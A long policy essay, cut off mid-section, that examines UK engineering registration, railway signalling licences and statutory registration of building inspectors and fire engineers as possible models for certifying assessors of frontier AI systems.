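The Council is now revising UK-SPEC. According to the Engineering Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2026), drafting began in August 2026, with separate working groups for UK-SPEC, the learning outcomes for degrees and other courses, and the registration rules. The Council plans a public consultation for early 2027 and has not approved any changes yet.

The Engineering Council will probably not add a separate competence for AI. In its *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025), a working group on AI advised against naming AI in the competences, because the text would soon be out of date and other technologies would deserve the same treatment. The group preferred to add technological and societal change to the learning outcomes first, and perhaps to the competences in a later review. The six workshops listed in the Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2025)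 included one on safe, secure and resilient systems, but none specifically on AI. The Council's October 2026 update does not mention AI.

This is sensible for a standard that has to cover every kind of engineer, but it means the next UK-SPEC is unlikely to help a client tell whether a Chartered Engineer can assess a frontier model. Clients would need a specialist standard for that, like the one for higher-risk buildings. The BCS has separately called for AI professionals to register, as the Engineering Council's newsletter *Engage October 2025* (2026) noted.

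The working group spent more time on how AI affects the review. The Science Council, which oversees registers of scientists, had received two portfolios that a language model had clearly written, and the applicants admitted it when asked. Most members of the subgroup on registration saw the interview as the safeguard, because a trained interviewer can quickly find gaps in someone's knowledge. They also expected deepfakes to threaten online interviews eventually. Language models have improved greatly since those discussions in 2024, so a polished portfolio is now weaker evidence than it was then. Institutions may have to rely more on interviews and hold more of them in person.

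### Why engineers should judge engineers

Registration avoids the employer's conflict of interest because people outside the firm judge the engineer's competence. The engineer also keeps the title when changing jobs, as Rae wanted.

Fellow engineers can also ask better questions than most clients. IStructE warns applicants that reviewers want to know what they did personally, not what their company does. A reviewer who has worked on tall buildings can ask why an engineer chose one staircase layout over another, and follow up if the answer is vague. O'Regan wants engineers to assume that a fire has already started and ask how the building will react. That kind of thinking is much easier to explore in an interview than in a written examination.

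Peer review also depends less on settled knowledge than an examination does. An examiner must decide the right answers in advance, but an interviewer can ask an applicant to defend a decision on which experts disagree. This may be registration's most attractive feature for a new field.

The duties that come with registration belong to the engineer personally. If a manager wants a finding closed, a registered assessor can cite a code of conduct that the manager did not write. This will not always be enough, but an unregistered assessor has less support for refusing.

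### Breadth, choice and self-interest

The most obvious weakness of registration is that the titles are broad. A client may read "Chartered Engineer" as proof that someone can do the job at hand, when the reviewers never considered that job. Defenders can fairly reply that registration is a minimum and that the employer or client should check the rest, but a client who could do that well would have less need of the register. The Council wrote a separate standard after Grenfell, which suggests that the general titles did not give clients enough information.

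Registration is also voluntary for most engineers. EngineeringUK's *Updates to engineering and technology workforce data* (2026) puts engineering and technology roles at 19% of UK jobs in 2025, or roughly six million. About 170,000 people living in the UK are on the register. Many of those six million jobs have little need for a registered engineer, but the register also includes people who no longer practise, and almost 18% of registrants are 70 or older. An engineer who loses the title for misconduct can still do any work that the law does not reserve.

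Clients can make registration matter by insisting on it. IStructE's *HRB Register Value Statement* says they must prove to the Building Safety Regulator that the people they appoint are competent, and offers the register as independent proof. But the Engineering Council's *Higher-risk buildings (HRB) registration* page calls it only "a means to demonstrate competence", so clients can use other evidence. James Byass, one of CIBSE's first two registrants, told Farrell that clients would be more comfortable demanding registration if more engineers had it. But engineers have less reason to go through a difficult review until clients demand registration. The law can resolve this by requiring registration, as it has for building inspectors and may do for fire engineers.

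The objection to peers judging peers is harder to answer. Registrants conduct the interviews, hold a majority on the committee and hear the appeals. The institutions also depend on members' fees. The Council's trustees list losing registrants and the income they bring as a high risk, and the register shrank by about 3,100 people in 2025. This gives institutions a reason to be lenient. They could also be too strict and keep competitors out, which is the "closed shop" that Sandom feared.

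The rules guard against some of this by requiring both assessors to agree and institutions to take reasonable steps to avoid conflicts of interest. The Council also audits the institutions. Its trustees worry that the government could give its regulatory role to another body, so the Council has a reason to keep standards high. CIBSE's list is short, which suggests that leniency is not the problem there. When its first registrants said that parts of the process were arduous, CIBSE replied that it was meant to be difficult.

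A difficult review can still pick the wrong people. Audits can show that an institution followed its procedure, and appeals can correct a departure from it, but neither shows whether the reviewers judged the engineer correctly. The Council could learn more by giving the same portfolios to separate pairs of reviewers and seeing how often the pairs agree. It could also compare the mistakes of registered and unregistered engineers, though serious mistakes are rare and can take years to appear.

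Peer review may be a particular problem for engineers from unusual backgrounds. Participants at a round table described in the Engineering Professors Council's *Engineering registration* said that complex and conservative procedures deter people outside traditional industry roles. Many people who evaluate frontier AI would be outside those roles.

A register of AI assessors would also need people qualified to review the first applicants. In a survey, one member of the Council's AI working group wrote that the Council's trained assessors were not equipped to assess people who build AI into engineering products, and that they knew of at least one real case. Judging people who assess frontier models would be even harder. Many of the best reviewers would come from the same few developers, evaluators and government institutes as the applicants, so they would often be judging colleagues, competitors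 or future employers.

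## A licence for each task in railway signalling

The Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE) issues a separate licence for each kind of work on signalling and railway telecommunications, and it grants one only after someone has watched the candidate at work. This is stricter than the Engineering Council's approach. The Council's reviewers read about an engineer's work and ask questions about it, but they never see the engineer do it, and they let the engineer decide which jobs to accept.

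### The wire at Clapham Junction

At 8:10 am on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in south London, then struck a third train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The barrister Anthony Hidden led the public inquiry and, in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), traced the accident to a single wire.

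The signal behind the stationary train should have turned red when that train occupied the track ahead. During rewiring, an installer should have disconnected an old wire at both ends, but he left one end attached to a fuse and the other loose beside the relay it had come from. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1989), further work two weeks later accidentally moved the wire. Its bare end touched the relay and fed current around the part of the circuit that detected the train, so the signal failed to turn red the next morning.

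British Rail, which ran the railway, already had rules against this. A 1983 instruction told staff to insulate and secure the ends of loose wires, but the installer had never received it. A 1987 instruction told testers to count the wires on every relay and terminal, which should have revealed an extra wire at the fuse, but many testers thought it was not in force. British Rail had let them believe they only had to check that the circuits worked, and that check would probably have found nothing wrong until the loose wire moved.

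In the 16th of his 93 recommendations, Hidden told British Rail to "urgently progress and monitor training and certification of testers". Rail Engineer's *Assuring competency* credits the inquiry with recommending an independent certification scheme, but his recommendations do not include one. The signal engineers went further than Hidden had asked. A subcommittee of their institution began work in 1991 and launched the licensing scheme in 1994, according to the institution's annual report (IRSE, 2025). The scheme covers designers, installers, maintainers and managers as well as testers.

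### How someone earns a licence

The IRSE describes the process for applicants:

1. **Category.** The candidate chooses a licence that fits the work they have been doing or are training to do.
2. **Checklist.** Each category has a competence assessment checklist, which lists the skills and underlying knowledge the work requires. The candidate writes a statement on every page, with examples of what they did, when and where. Photographs, work plans or designs can support it.
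3. **Logbook.** The candidate collects evidence of work experience, training, mentoring and qualifications.
4. **Workplace assessment.** A workplace assessor from an approved assessing agency watches the candidate work, either on the job or in a simulation or training school. The assessor also asks about other situations, such as which other ways of terminating a wire would suit the cable.
5. **Competence assessment.** A second person, the competence assessor, questions the candidate about the logbook, the workplace assessment and the knowledge behind the work.
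6. **Submission.** The agency sends the checklist, the relevant logbook pages and any other evidence to the IRSE, whose staff check that nothing is missing.
7. **Decision.** An IRSE authoriser reviews the application and decides whether to grant the licence.

Applicants have to describe work they have done rather than what they would do, so a candidate who has only read about crimping a wire will struggle to fill in the page.

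A licence lasts ten years, which would be a long time in frontier AI. It lapses earlier unless a competence assessor checks after five years that the holder has kept their skills and knowledge up to date. After ten years the holder needs a full assessment, but only by a competence assessor, according to *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). If that assessor relies on an interview, as in the first application, someone could keep a licence for decades after one observed assessment.

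The IRSE can also act between assessments. Anyone can complain if they believe that a licence holder is incompetent, has broken the scheme's rules of conduct or has knowingly done wrong. A subcommittee reviews the technical evidence. According to IRSE's *Licensing*, if the subcommittee upholds the complaint, the holder may have to retrain or may receive an endorsement, which is a public record of the complaint. In the most serious cases, the IRSE may revoke the licence.

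In December 2024 the scheme had 5,856 active licence holders. The IRSE also assesses engineers for the Engineering Council, but only 498 of its members were on the Council's register. It sets written examinations too, and half the candidates passed the advanced modules that year, but none of the licensing steps above includes a written examination.

### Who checks the checkers

UKAS accredits the IRSE to ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, and audits the scheme every year. The IRSE in turn audits each assessing agency every year, according to IRSE's *Forms for Auditors*. There were 23 agencies at the end of 2024.

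IRSE's *Assessing Agencies* says that the agencies are often employers of people who do licensable work, including Network Rail, Siemens and London Underground. An employer that is an approved agency can carry out both assessments of its own staff. Candidates whose employers are not agencies can go to an outside agency. The IRSE's authoriser makes the final decision, but sees only the paperwork. An employer that assesses its own staff therefore still has much of the influence that worried critics of in-house assessment, though it now has to use somebody else's checklist and let outsiders inspect its records.

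The IRSE scheme matters because Network Rail requires it. Network Rail's *Competence Standard Module* (2023) covers everyone who needs an IRSE licence to do signal engineering on its infrastructure. An employer can avoid the requirement by showing that another system gives "fundamental equivalence" in assuring competence. This exception is sensible because it prevents the IRSE from shutting out a firm with a good system of its own, though someone still has to decide whether that system is good enough.

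A legal duty also underlies Network Rail's rule. Guidance from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates the railways, says there must be an accurate and up-to-date record of each safety-critical worker's assessment. A licence helps an employer provide that record.

Even a licence for one task can be too broad, because a functional tester might know one kind of signalling well and another hardly at all. Network Rail therefore treats the licence as proof of general competence and requires testers to hold a separate certificate for specific systems and equipment. The tester's employer awards that certificate, generally for two years, after reviewing the tester's experience and interviewing them. The licensing scheme began as an alternative to relying on employers, but employers still judge whether a tester is competent to work on specific systems and equipment.

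### The checking roles, and the one that is missing

UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists all 51 categories that its accreditation covers. Several are for people who check the work of others, and IRSE's *Licence categories with prerequisites* shows that two of these require an earlier licence.

| Licence | What the holder does | Earlier licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling design verifier | Checks another designer's work | A current design licence that matches the work |
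| Signalling verification tester | Compares the installed wiring with the drawings | None |
| Signalling functional tester | Checks that the equipment works electrically as the drawings require | None |
| Signalling principles tester | Tests the system using knowledge of signalling principles | None |
| Signalling tester in charge | Plans and runs the testing | A testing licence, current or past, that the IRSE has not revoked |

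There are also licences for technical investigators and lead technical investigators.

The IRSE requires a design verifier to hold a design licence and then pass another assessment in verification. It therefore does not assume that a good designer can check designs, which is a good answer to Andrew Rae's complaint that doing a task and reviewing it are separate abilities.

The principles tester comes closest to a safety assessor. A functional tester compares the equipment with the drawings and could miss a mistake in the drawings. A principles tester is more likely to find that mistake because they work from an understanding of what signalling must never do, such as let two trains onto conflicting routes.

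A person needs a licence to compare wires with a drawing, but none of the 51 categories is for judging a whole safety case, so an assessor can do that without one. The engineering management licences are for senior people, but their titles refer to work such as studies, installation and maintenance. Lloyd's Register Rail's assessors on the Cambrian line might have held licences for other tasks, but the current list has none for deciding whether a supplier's evidence is good enough.

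The most likely reason is that the IRSE's method suits work that someone can observe in a short time and compare with a known answer. A workplace assessor can see whether a tester counts the wires correctly. A safety assessment may take months, much of it spent reading, and an observer may not know whether the conclusion is right. There are also probably too few safety assessors to justify a category.

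The scheme is therefore good evidence that an industry can license thousands of people for bounded technical checks, but much weaker evidence that anyone can license people to make the final judgement. A scheme for AI assessors could copy the IRSE's approach for tasks such as checking that a test ran as its designers specified, but would need another approach for deciding whether a developer's whole argument holds.

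### Why watch people work

Clapham is still the best argument for watching installers work. Hidden found that some installers followed dangerous practices of their own, such as leaving old wires in place, and that managers never noticed. A CV would not have revealed these practices, and an interviewer might have missed them too if the installer knew the correct answer or thought his own method was normal. A workplace assessor who knew what to look for would have had a good chance of seeing the loose wires.

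A client also learns much more from a task licence than from a general title. If a contractor sends a licensed functional tester, the client knows which work the tester has shown they can do and which work the licence does not cover. The tester can take the licence to another employer but has to keep it current.

Paul Darlington, a retired signalling and telecoms engineer who edits the IRSE's magazine, compares the scheme with electrical inspections of rented homes in England. The two main bodies that register electrical contractors there assess one "qualified supervisor" at each firm, who is supposed to make sure everyone else is competent. His article in Rail Engineer cites an investigation by the magazine E&T, which found contractors completing inspection reports without entering the property.

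The comparison is a fair argument for assessing every worker, but an assessment may not detect misconduct. An electrician who never enters the house may still know how to inspect it. Observing that electrician for a day would prove little, because people take more care when someone is watching. The threat of losing a licence might work better, if somebody notices the misconduct and complains.

Darlington accepts that the scheme may look complex and costly. An industry has to write and update a checklist for every task and find assessors for each one. Railway signalling has thousands of workers to share that cost, but a new occupation with a few hundred would have to pay more for each licence or define its tasks more broadly.

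### Waterloo, August 2017

Early on 15 August 2017, a passenger train left London Waterloo on a green signal and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. No injuries were reported. The passenger train had run over a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The points were about halfway between their two positions, but the signalling system had wrongly detected them as correctly set.

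Contractors were rebuilding part of the station and modifying its signalling. To test the changes, they used a desk of switches that imitated trackside equipment, including these points. In June, engineers altered the circuits that detected the points' position, but nobody updated the desk to match. On 13 August a principles tester at the control centre in Wimbledon noticed that the simulation was wrong and phoned a functional tester at Waterloo, who devised a fix using four extra wires.

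Under Network Rail's rules, the functional tester had safe ways to solve the problem. For a fix during his shift, he could have used numbered temporary wires, which testers record and remove before trains run. For anything longer, he should have logged the fault so that designers could draw and check a modification. He did neither, and RAIB concluded that he probably fitted the wires himself while the installers were at lunch. He left no record because he expected someone to remove all the test wiring before the line reopened, but nobody did.

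He had first obtained his licences as a verification tester and a functional tester in 2003 and 2004. He had no licence for the design work he did that day, and no certificate for installation. Network Rail's rules also barred him from testing his own design or installation. The limits of his role were clear enough from his licences, but he exceeded them and nobody stopped him.

There had been a warning in 2012, when he lost his certificate of competency, the separate approval for specific work, after signing that the testing of some points was complete. He had relied on another person's assurance that it would be done. OSL Rail, the testing contractor, hired him the following year and gave him a mentor, and he regained the certificate in 2014. OSL's plan for him mentioned "soft skills", but the methods in it covered only technical skills. In March 2017 OSL again certified him as competent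 for functional testing.

Other people with long experience also made mistakes. The tester in charge had let his licence expire, though Network Rail's procedures allowed him to continue while he was renewing it. The test plan required someone to lock the points in a safe position, but he assumed that other staff would do it and did not check. Two engineers who approved the test desk's design did not make sure that the main signalling drawings showed its wiring. Their roles did not require a particular IRSE licence, though both held licences related to design.

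RAIB found that people had acted in ways "inconsistent with the processes in which they had been assessed as competent". It identified an underlying weakness in how OSL, Network Rail and the designer Mott MacDonald managed competence. Their systems covered technical skills but gave too little attention to what the industry calls non-technical skills, such as recognising when to stop and ask for help. RAIB addressed its recommendations to those three companies, not the IRSE, though it expected Network Rail to need the IRSE's help.

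The licences may still have been useful, and better questions might have helped. The functional tester poorly understood how testing, design and installation fit together, and did not fully understand why testers may use only registered temporary wires. An interviewer could have asked about both, but would have found it harder to discover what he would do when a colleague was waiting for a fix. He said he felt under pressure to solve the problem, though RAIB found no evidence that undue pressure had influenced his decision. Like the Cambrian assessor, he was dealing with a real problem and accepted a plausible answer without the proper check.

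### What the industry changed

Oliver Stewart of ORR described the response to RAIB in a letter (Stewart, 2022, in *RAIB Report*). Network Rail had taken nine actions, including briefing senior people at its 24 main suppliers, publishing online lessons with films based on real signalling incidents, and writing a standard for evaluating non-technical skills.

It also reviewed the IRSE's complaints process and found it unclear who was responsible for making a complaint. The IRSE cannot punish misconduct that nobody reports, so this was a serious gap. Network Rail made its signalling asset managers accountable for considering whether a complaint was necessary and, if so, raising it. It regarded the change as a success, and cited a design error at Wilton Junction in 2021, after which the responsible person "self-nominated" a complaint.

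Network Rail reported fewer incidents caused by poor behaviour, such as ignoring processes or standards. Stewart repeats this without giving figures, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was or whether the new training caused it. ORR nevertheless recorded all three of RAIB's recommendations as implemented.

OSL was more critical of the industry's progress, including its own. It told ORR that companies had been "anything but consistent" in introducing non-technical skills. Network Rail had chosen to assess seven skills, and others had chosen five. OSL wanted everyone to agree on one set of skills and one way of assessing them. Otherwise, a tester could behave the same way for two employers and pass one's assessment but fail the other's.

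By 2023, RAIB had investigated six incidents in which people had wrongly applied design standards or testing processes introduced after Clapham, including Waterloo, a derailment at Dalwhinnie in Scotland and a signalling failure at Wingfield in Derbyshire. These incidents show that a licensing scheme cannot be the only protection, even one with workplace assessments and regular audits, though licensing may have prevented others.

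Network Rail has since revised its handbook for testing signalling during maintenance, including the module on staff competence. ORR (2025) notes that suppliers and contractors must also meet the new requirements.

The licensing scheme may also change. In 2024 the IRSE was reviewing it and preparing a survey for all licence holders, and Network Rail had earlier said that it was influencing new behavioural assessments for licences. These assessments would be worth studying for anyone who wants to license safety assessors. The IRSE already knows how to check whether a tester can count wires. It would be more useful to learn whether two of its assessors who watched the same tester deal with an awkward fault would agree on how well the tester judged when to stop.

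## Work reserved by law for building inspectors and fire engineers

Network Rail can insist on licensed testers because it owns the railway and buys the work, but people who move into a new flat have no such power. The developer usually chooses who checks the building, and by the time residents arrive, plaster hides most of what the inspector should have looked at. They cannot judge the inspector's work, even though a mistake could kill them. A voluntary register does little for them, because a poor inspector can ignore it and a developer may have no reason to ask for it. Many people therefore conclude that the law should reserve this work for those who have proved they can do it.

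Since the Grenfell Tower fire, the UK government has accepted this argument for two occupations in England. Parliament has already reserved building inspection, so there is some evidence of the benefits and drawbacks. The government has promised to do the same for part of fire engineering, but Parliament has not yet passed the law.

### What was wrong with building control

Building inspectors check plans and visit sites to judge whether building work complies with the Building Regulations. Clients, designers and contractors remain responsible for complying, so the inspector assesses other people's work. In England, private firms compete with local councils to provide this service.

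The UK government's *Problem statement for the Building Control Independent Panel* summarises the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's findings on building control in Kensington and Chelsea, the tower's borough. The Inquiry found failures by individuals in the council's building control service and by the service as a whole, partly because the council lacked capacity. They did not properly challenge the use of combustible products. Other councils had similar shortcomings. The Inquiry also found that private building control firms' commercial incentive to win and keep clients conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had created a similar conflict for councils.

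Registration can help with individual failings, but it does not give a council more staff or stop an inspector's employer from worrying about losing a client.

### Four classes of inspector

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, at first part of HSE, and required it to register everyone who inspects buildings. The regulator consulted on a competence framework in late 2022 and published it in April 2023. The register opened in October 2023, according to the regulator's *Building inspector competence framework*.

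Class 1 is for trainees, Class 2 for building inspectors, Class 3 for specialists and Class 4 for technical managers. Inspectors choose the class that suits the complexity and risk of their work. The Building Safety Regulator's *Registered building inspectors* tells them to also decide which types of building they can work on, and whether they are competent to assess plans, inspect sites or both. Everyone except a trainee then needs a certificate of competence from an independent scheme authorised by the regulator. The regulator's *Register as a building inspector* lists fees of £336 to register and £216 a year after that.

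Registered inspectors must follow a code of conduct that forbids them to act beyond their competence. Anyone can look an inspector up online and see their class, the types of building they may work on and any conditions on their registration. A client learns more from this than from the title "Chartered Engineer". Since April 2024, it has been a crime to work as a building inspector without registration.

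### The deadline of 6 April 2024

In early 2024, the new law seemed as if it might halt building control. Lorna Stimpson, chief executive of Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council teams, warned the government that a "significant number" of councils would be unable to do the work after 6 April. Nobody knew exactly how many inspectors there were, but Gayne's *Race against time before April* reported a loose consensus of 4,000 to 5,000. Gavin Dunn, who ran one of the bodies overseeing the assessments, told Gayne that if the country needed 4,500, "there won't be 4,500 people available in April".

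RICS, the surveyors' professional body, also wrote to ministers. It said that expertise had begun to leave the profession in 2022 and 2023, and that it had heard of inspectors suffering extreme stress, anxiety and depression.

RICS and the regulator disagreed about whether inspectors had been given enough time. Before the deadline, RICS complained that inspectors had learned only during 2023 which bodies would assess them and by what criteria. Ashcroft (2024), writing for the regulator in *Why BSR is extending building control registration date*, later argued that it had regularly told the profession what standards to expect. These points can both be true, because inspectors could read the competence framework a year before the deadline but could not prepare properly for an assessment until they knew what it would involve.

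The Welsh government gave its inspectors until 30 September. In England, the regulator's director, White (2024), announced a 13-week extension on 14 March, about three weeks before the deadline. Experienced inspectors could keep working until 6 July at the level for which they were seeking a certificate, if they had registered as trainees and started an assessment by 6 April. They lost this right only if they had failed twice, so someone who had failed once could still lawfully do the work that the assessment was meant to protect. The regulator probably had little choice, because some areas might otherwise have had no inspector.

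Building control continued to operate. HSE's *Registration data reflects Building Control Profession’s commitment to high standards* (2024) reports that 4,049 people had registered in England and Wales by 30 July 2024.

| Class | Role | Certificate of competence | Number registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trainee | Not required | 1,971 |
| 2 | Building inspector | Required | 1,614 |
| 3 | Specialist inspector | Required | 464 |
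| 4 | Technical manager | Required | 516 |

The first three classes add up to 4,049, so the technical managers must also appear in another class.

The total is weak evidence of the industry's commitment to high standards, which is how HSE interpreted it, because people have to join the register to keep their jobs. The workforce was also less qualified than the total suggests. Only 2,078 people, just over half, were in Class 2 or 3, and the rest were trainees who normally had to work under supervision. Some trainees were newcomers, but others were probably experienced inspectors who had not passed, were still waiting for results, or worked in Wales, where the deadline was the end of September. HSE did not give separate figures for these groups, so nobody can calculate from the total how many experienced inspectors the new law removed.

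### Two years later

The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), chaired by Dame Judith Hackitt, reported in May that England's building control system was about 2,000 inspectors short. It expected another 1,500 to retire by 2035. LABC's *Government response to Grenfell Tower Inquiry report* mentions 200 new council surveyors over two years, which is welcome but far too few.

Most of this shortage has causes other than registration. The panel described shortfalls that had built up over decades, an ageing workforce and council salaries that cannot match private ones. Some councils lose newly trained inspectors after only a few years. But registration may be making the shortage worse. Inspectors have to prove their competence again at intervals, and the panel heard that this process was too rigid and "exam heavy". It feared that experienced inspectors would leave rather than go through the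 approaching round.

The panel wants the regulator to rely more on experience and continuing professional development (CPD), and less on exams. That would probably keep more inspectors in work, but it would also make it easier for someone whose skills have declined to stay registered, since a CPD record mostly shows what a person has studied. The regulator could instead review a sample of each inspector's recent decisions, which would reflect the job more closely than an exam or a list of courses.

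It is much harder to tell whether inspections have improved. The regulator also inspects the councils and firms that employ inspectors, and the research company Verian studied those visits for HSE in *Iterating and improving building control body inspections* (2026). The regulator's auditors said that practices were getting stronger. The councils and firms had written new policies, trained staff and begun to record each inspector's class on reports. However, Verian called the findings indicative. Only 38 organisations took part, all of them volunteers, and much of what they described was better paperwork.

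A better study would compare the defects that inspectors missed before and after registration. The panel found that existing data do not reliably record inspections, their outcomes or enforcement, so nobody can currently do that study nationwide.

The panel was clearer about the problems registration had left unsolved. For most buildings, the developer still chooses who checks the work. This puts pressure on fees, and low fees encourage inspectors to make fewer visits. The panel heard of house types and extensions that inspectors saw only on completion, after structural defects had gone undetected. A private firm that wants formal enforcement action must hand the project back to the council, and some firms may delay this to avoid upsetting the client. A registered inspector may be able to recognise a dangerous design but still work for a company that would lose money by objecting to it.

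Hackitt's panel therefore wants to stop developers from choosing who inspects their projects. A smaller number of public bodies would decide who inspects each project, according to competence, capacity and risk. In its initial response, the government accepted the panel's overall diagnosis but called for careful sequencing of the changes.

### A profession with no single way in

Inspectors at least had a recognised job when Parliament decided to regulate them. Fire engineers were in a more awkward position, because anyone in England can use the title and people reach the work by many different routes. In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry made three recommendations about this:

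- **Recommendation 15.** The law should recognise and protect the profession, and an independent body should set standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct.
- **Recommendation 16.** The government should urgently increase the number of places on good master's courses.
- **Recommendation 17.** The government should bring together practising and academic fire engineers, with other professionals, to write an authoritative statement of what a competent fire engineer knows and can do.

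The government accepted all three and set up a panel of eight in April 2025, chaired by a civil servant. According to the UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025), the panel held 11 meetings and engagement sessions. It consulted professional bodies, consultants, clients and fire services, and reviewed academic research.

The Fire Engineers Advisory Panel (2025) published its Authoritative Statement in December 2025. Because there was no common qualification, the panel began with the purpose of the job. It defined fire engineers as professionals who develop and deliver engineering solutions that protect people, and limit harm to their surroundings, in a fire. It took part of this wording from the body that regulates engineers in Ontario. The panel then identified the piece of work a fire engineer should be responsible for, and used that to work out what the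 engineer needs to know.

Fire engineers must understand how fires develop, how to prevent them, how people behave in them, how buildings and their systems work, and what firefighters need. They must also understand the regulations that apply throughout a building's life, analyse problems well, and explain their conclusions to people in other professions.

In future, a typical entrant would take an accredited degree and then practise under a regulated fire engineer before applying to register. The panel would allow an apprenticeship instead of the degree if it led to the same standard. Other engineering professions work this way, but this route cannot produce the first members because no regulated fire engineers exist yet to supervise them. The panel therefore asked for a separate route for people already doing the job.

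### Why the panel chose the fire safety strategy

A law that reserves "fire engineering" would be difficult to enforce, since architects and structural engineers also make decisions that affect fires. The panel chose one task, responsibility for a building's fire safety strategy. In its view, the strategy should contain:

- the features of the building that a fire could affect, or that help to prevent or control one
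- a technical demonstration of how the building will perform during a fire, with the assumptions and uncertainties
- an explanation of how the safety systems interact, and how reliable they are
- how everyone inside will stay safe, including people who are vulnerable
- a plan for firefighters to intervene
- a plan for managing and maintaining the building over its lifetime

This resembles a safety case for fire. The panel chose it because it is where the separate decisions of architects, structural engineers and other specialists have to fit together. Even if each specialist makes a reasonable choice, the building could still be dangerous, for instance if a ventilation system spread smoke into the only escape route. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing such dangers, and the panel wants the law to specify who that is.

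Writing the strategy is a good function to reserve because a regulator can ask to see the document and the name of the person who wrote it. The panel also wanted to protect the title "fire engineer" so that clients would not mistake an unregistered adviser for a registered one.

There was no authoritative definition of a fire safety strategy, and fire engineers approached it in different ways. The law also does not require one with an application to build a tower block. The UK government had said that it did, but corrected the mistake in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Recommendation 10 of the Inquiry would create this requirement for higher-risk buildings. The panel agreed to start there but wanted the government to consider other buildings and critical infrastructure where a fire could kill many people.

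### No detailed framework yet

The panel's statement was meant to guide the future regulator, universities and the profession until the law was ready. The panel said it did not prescribe a competency framework. It did not explain this decision in detail, but the regulator will have to maintain and enforce the standards, and the government had not yet decided who the regulator would be.

The panel recommended that the regulator draw on existing frameworks, including one from 1980 and another from 2022. José Torero, a panel member, had co-written the 2022 framework.

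Leaving out the detail made agreement easier, and the panel reported a broad consensus that its approach was sensible. But people can agree that a fire engineer should understand human behaviour without agreeing on how much, or on how to test it. An examiner could not set a pass mark from the statement, and universities have a similar problem because the government has told them to base their courses on it until something more detailed is available.

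### Fire engineers who check other people's work

Many fire engineers work for building control bodies and fire services, where they assess designs and advise on whether they comply with the law, but never write a fire safety strategy themselves. Others test and certify products, or carry out desktop assessments, which the Inquiry had criticised. The panel wanted all of them to meet standards of qualification, competence and ethics comparable to those for designers, because their decisions carry similar influence and risk.

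The panel's most useful advice for anyone concerned with safety assessors is that people who review fire strategies should be competent, as well as those who write them. Otherwise, a skilled engineer could put a weak argument to a reviewer who could not see the problem. The panel did not say whether a reviewer should need different skills. A fire engineer who reviews strategies might need a second assessment, as a signalling design verifier does.

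The government may also overlook the advice on comparable standards for reviewers. Its published list of the principles it accepts includes the protected title and the reserved strategy, but not these standards. The list is not exhaustive, so the government may still adopt them.

### What happened in 2026

The government promised to consult during 2026 on how it would regulate fire engineers, but its September progress report does not mention such a consultation. It did run three related consultations, though none was a substitute. They covered a single regulator for construction, the building professions generally (as a call for evidence), and fire risk assessors, who do a separate job in existing buildings. The government plans to require fire risk assessors to be certified by an accredited body.

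The government set up the Fire Engineers Transitional Board, which is supposed to develop the competency framework, training standards and routes to registration. Its members include Torero, Barbara Lane and Luke Bisby from the original panel, and the Engineering Council, the Institution of Fire Engineers, the architects' regulator and the fire chiefs also have seats. The September report describes no completed work by the board. The government has also offered universities £13 million for more teaching, master's places and research in fire engineering.

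The next steps will take years. *A single construction regulator* (Wilkinson, 2026), written for the Institution of Fire Engineers, says the government expects to publish a strategy for all the building professions in spring 2027 and to begin setting up the single regulator from 2028. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) gives a target of 31 December 2029 for the legal recognition of fire engineers, more than twelve years after the Grenfell fire.

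### Is the restriction worth its price?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that it reaches people who would never volunteer. Only three engineers had joined the voluntary register for higher-risk buildings through CIBSE by July 2026. The register of building inspectors had thousands of names within a year, because inspectors would otherwise have lost their work. The comparison is rough because the occupations differ in size, but about 2,000 of those inspectors had passed an assessment to reach Class 2 or 3, and it is unlikely that so many would have done so voluntarily.

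A legal duty also limits whom a client can hire. Currently, a developer who dislikes a careful fire engineer can hire a less careful one with no recognised qualification. Under the planned law, the replacement would also have to be on the register and could be removed for misconduct. Hackitt's panel thought such oversight could succeed. It called gas and electrical work, where regulators license and reassess installers, the clearest example of self-certification that works, but gave no accident figures.

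However, a shortage of experts can also be dangerous. If a council loses two of its five inspectors because they fail or refuse an assessment, the remaining three may be better on average but still miss more problems, because they have less time for each site. Whether the public gains depends on how bad the departing inspectors were, and nobody appears to have measured that. The case for a strict deadline is therefore much stronger when there are enough competent people to do the work.

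All fire engineers will also have to prove their competence to the new regulator, whatever their experience or qualifications. In *What to expect from Fire Engineering Reform*, Pells expects the same result as in building control, where some people registered and others gave up restricted work or left the industry. Pells is a director of PRP, which has advised the government on fire safety reform.

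The government seems to have learned from the inspectors' deadline. It will not require a registered fire engineer to write the strategy for a higher-risk building until there are enough registered engineers, and it may phase in the wider reforms. This should avoid another last-minute extension. Until the requirement takes effect, residents of a new tower will depend on whoever the developer chose to write the strategy, and some towers may not have one.

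Some of the delay is avoidable. Passing the original law took years, but under the revised Building Act the regulator decides what an inspector must show to register, so it can change the criteria much faster, without a new Act of Parliament. The same approach would suit fire engineering, where the panel has already identified the work to reserve and the detailed framework could follow.

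## Voluntary registers and accredited firms for AI assessors

Fire engineers already had master's courses and a recognisable job before anyone proposed to regulate them, and preparing a fire safety strategy was a specific task that Parliament could reserve for qualified engineers. AI assurance was less established as a profession when the UK government considered it in September 2025. About 12,500 people in Britain worked in the field, but there was no agreement on what they should know.

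There are two main proposals for fixing this. The British government wants to start with people, by creating a voluntary profession of AI assessors. A group of researchers led by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wants to start with the firms that would audit the most advanced AI developers. The proposals overlap, because the government may want to accredit firms later and the firms in Brundage's proposal would employ certified people.

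### Why the UK government chose people first

The UK government wrote its roadmap partly to help the AI assurance industry grow. It counted 524 companies in that market in 2024, but the quality of what they sold was unclear. It cited World Privacy Forum research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

The government compared three ways to raise quality, and saw problems with each.

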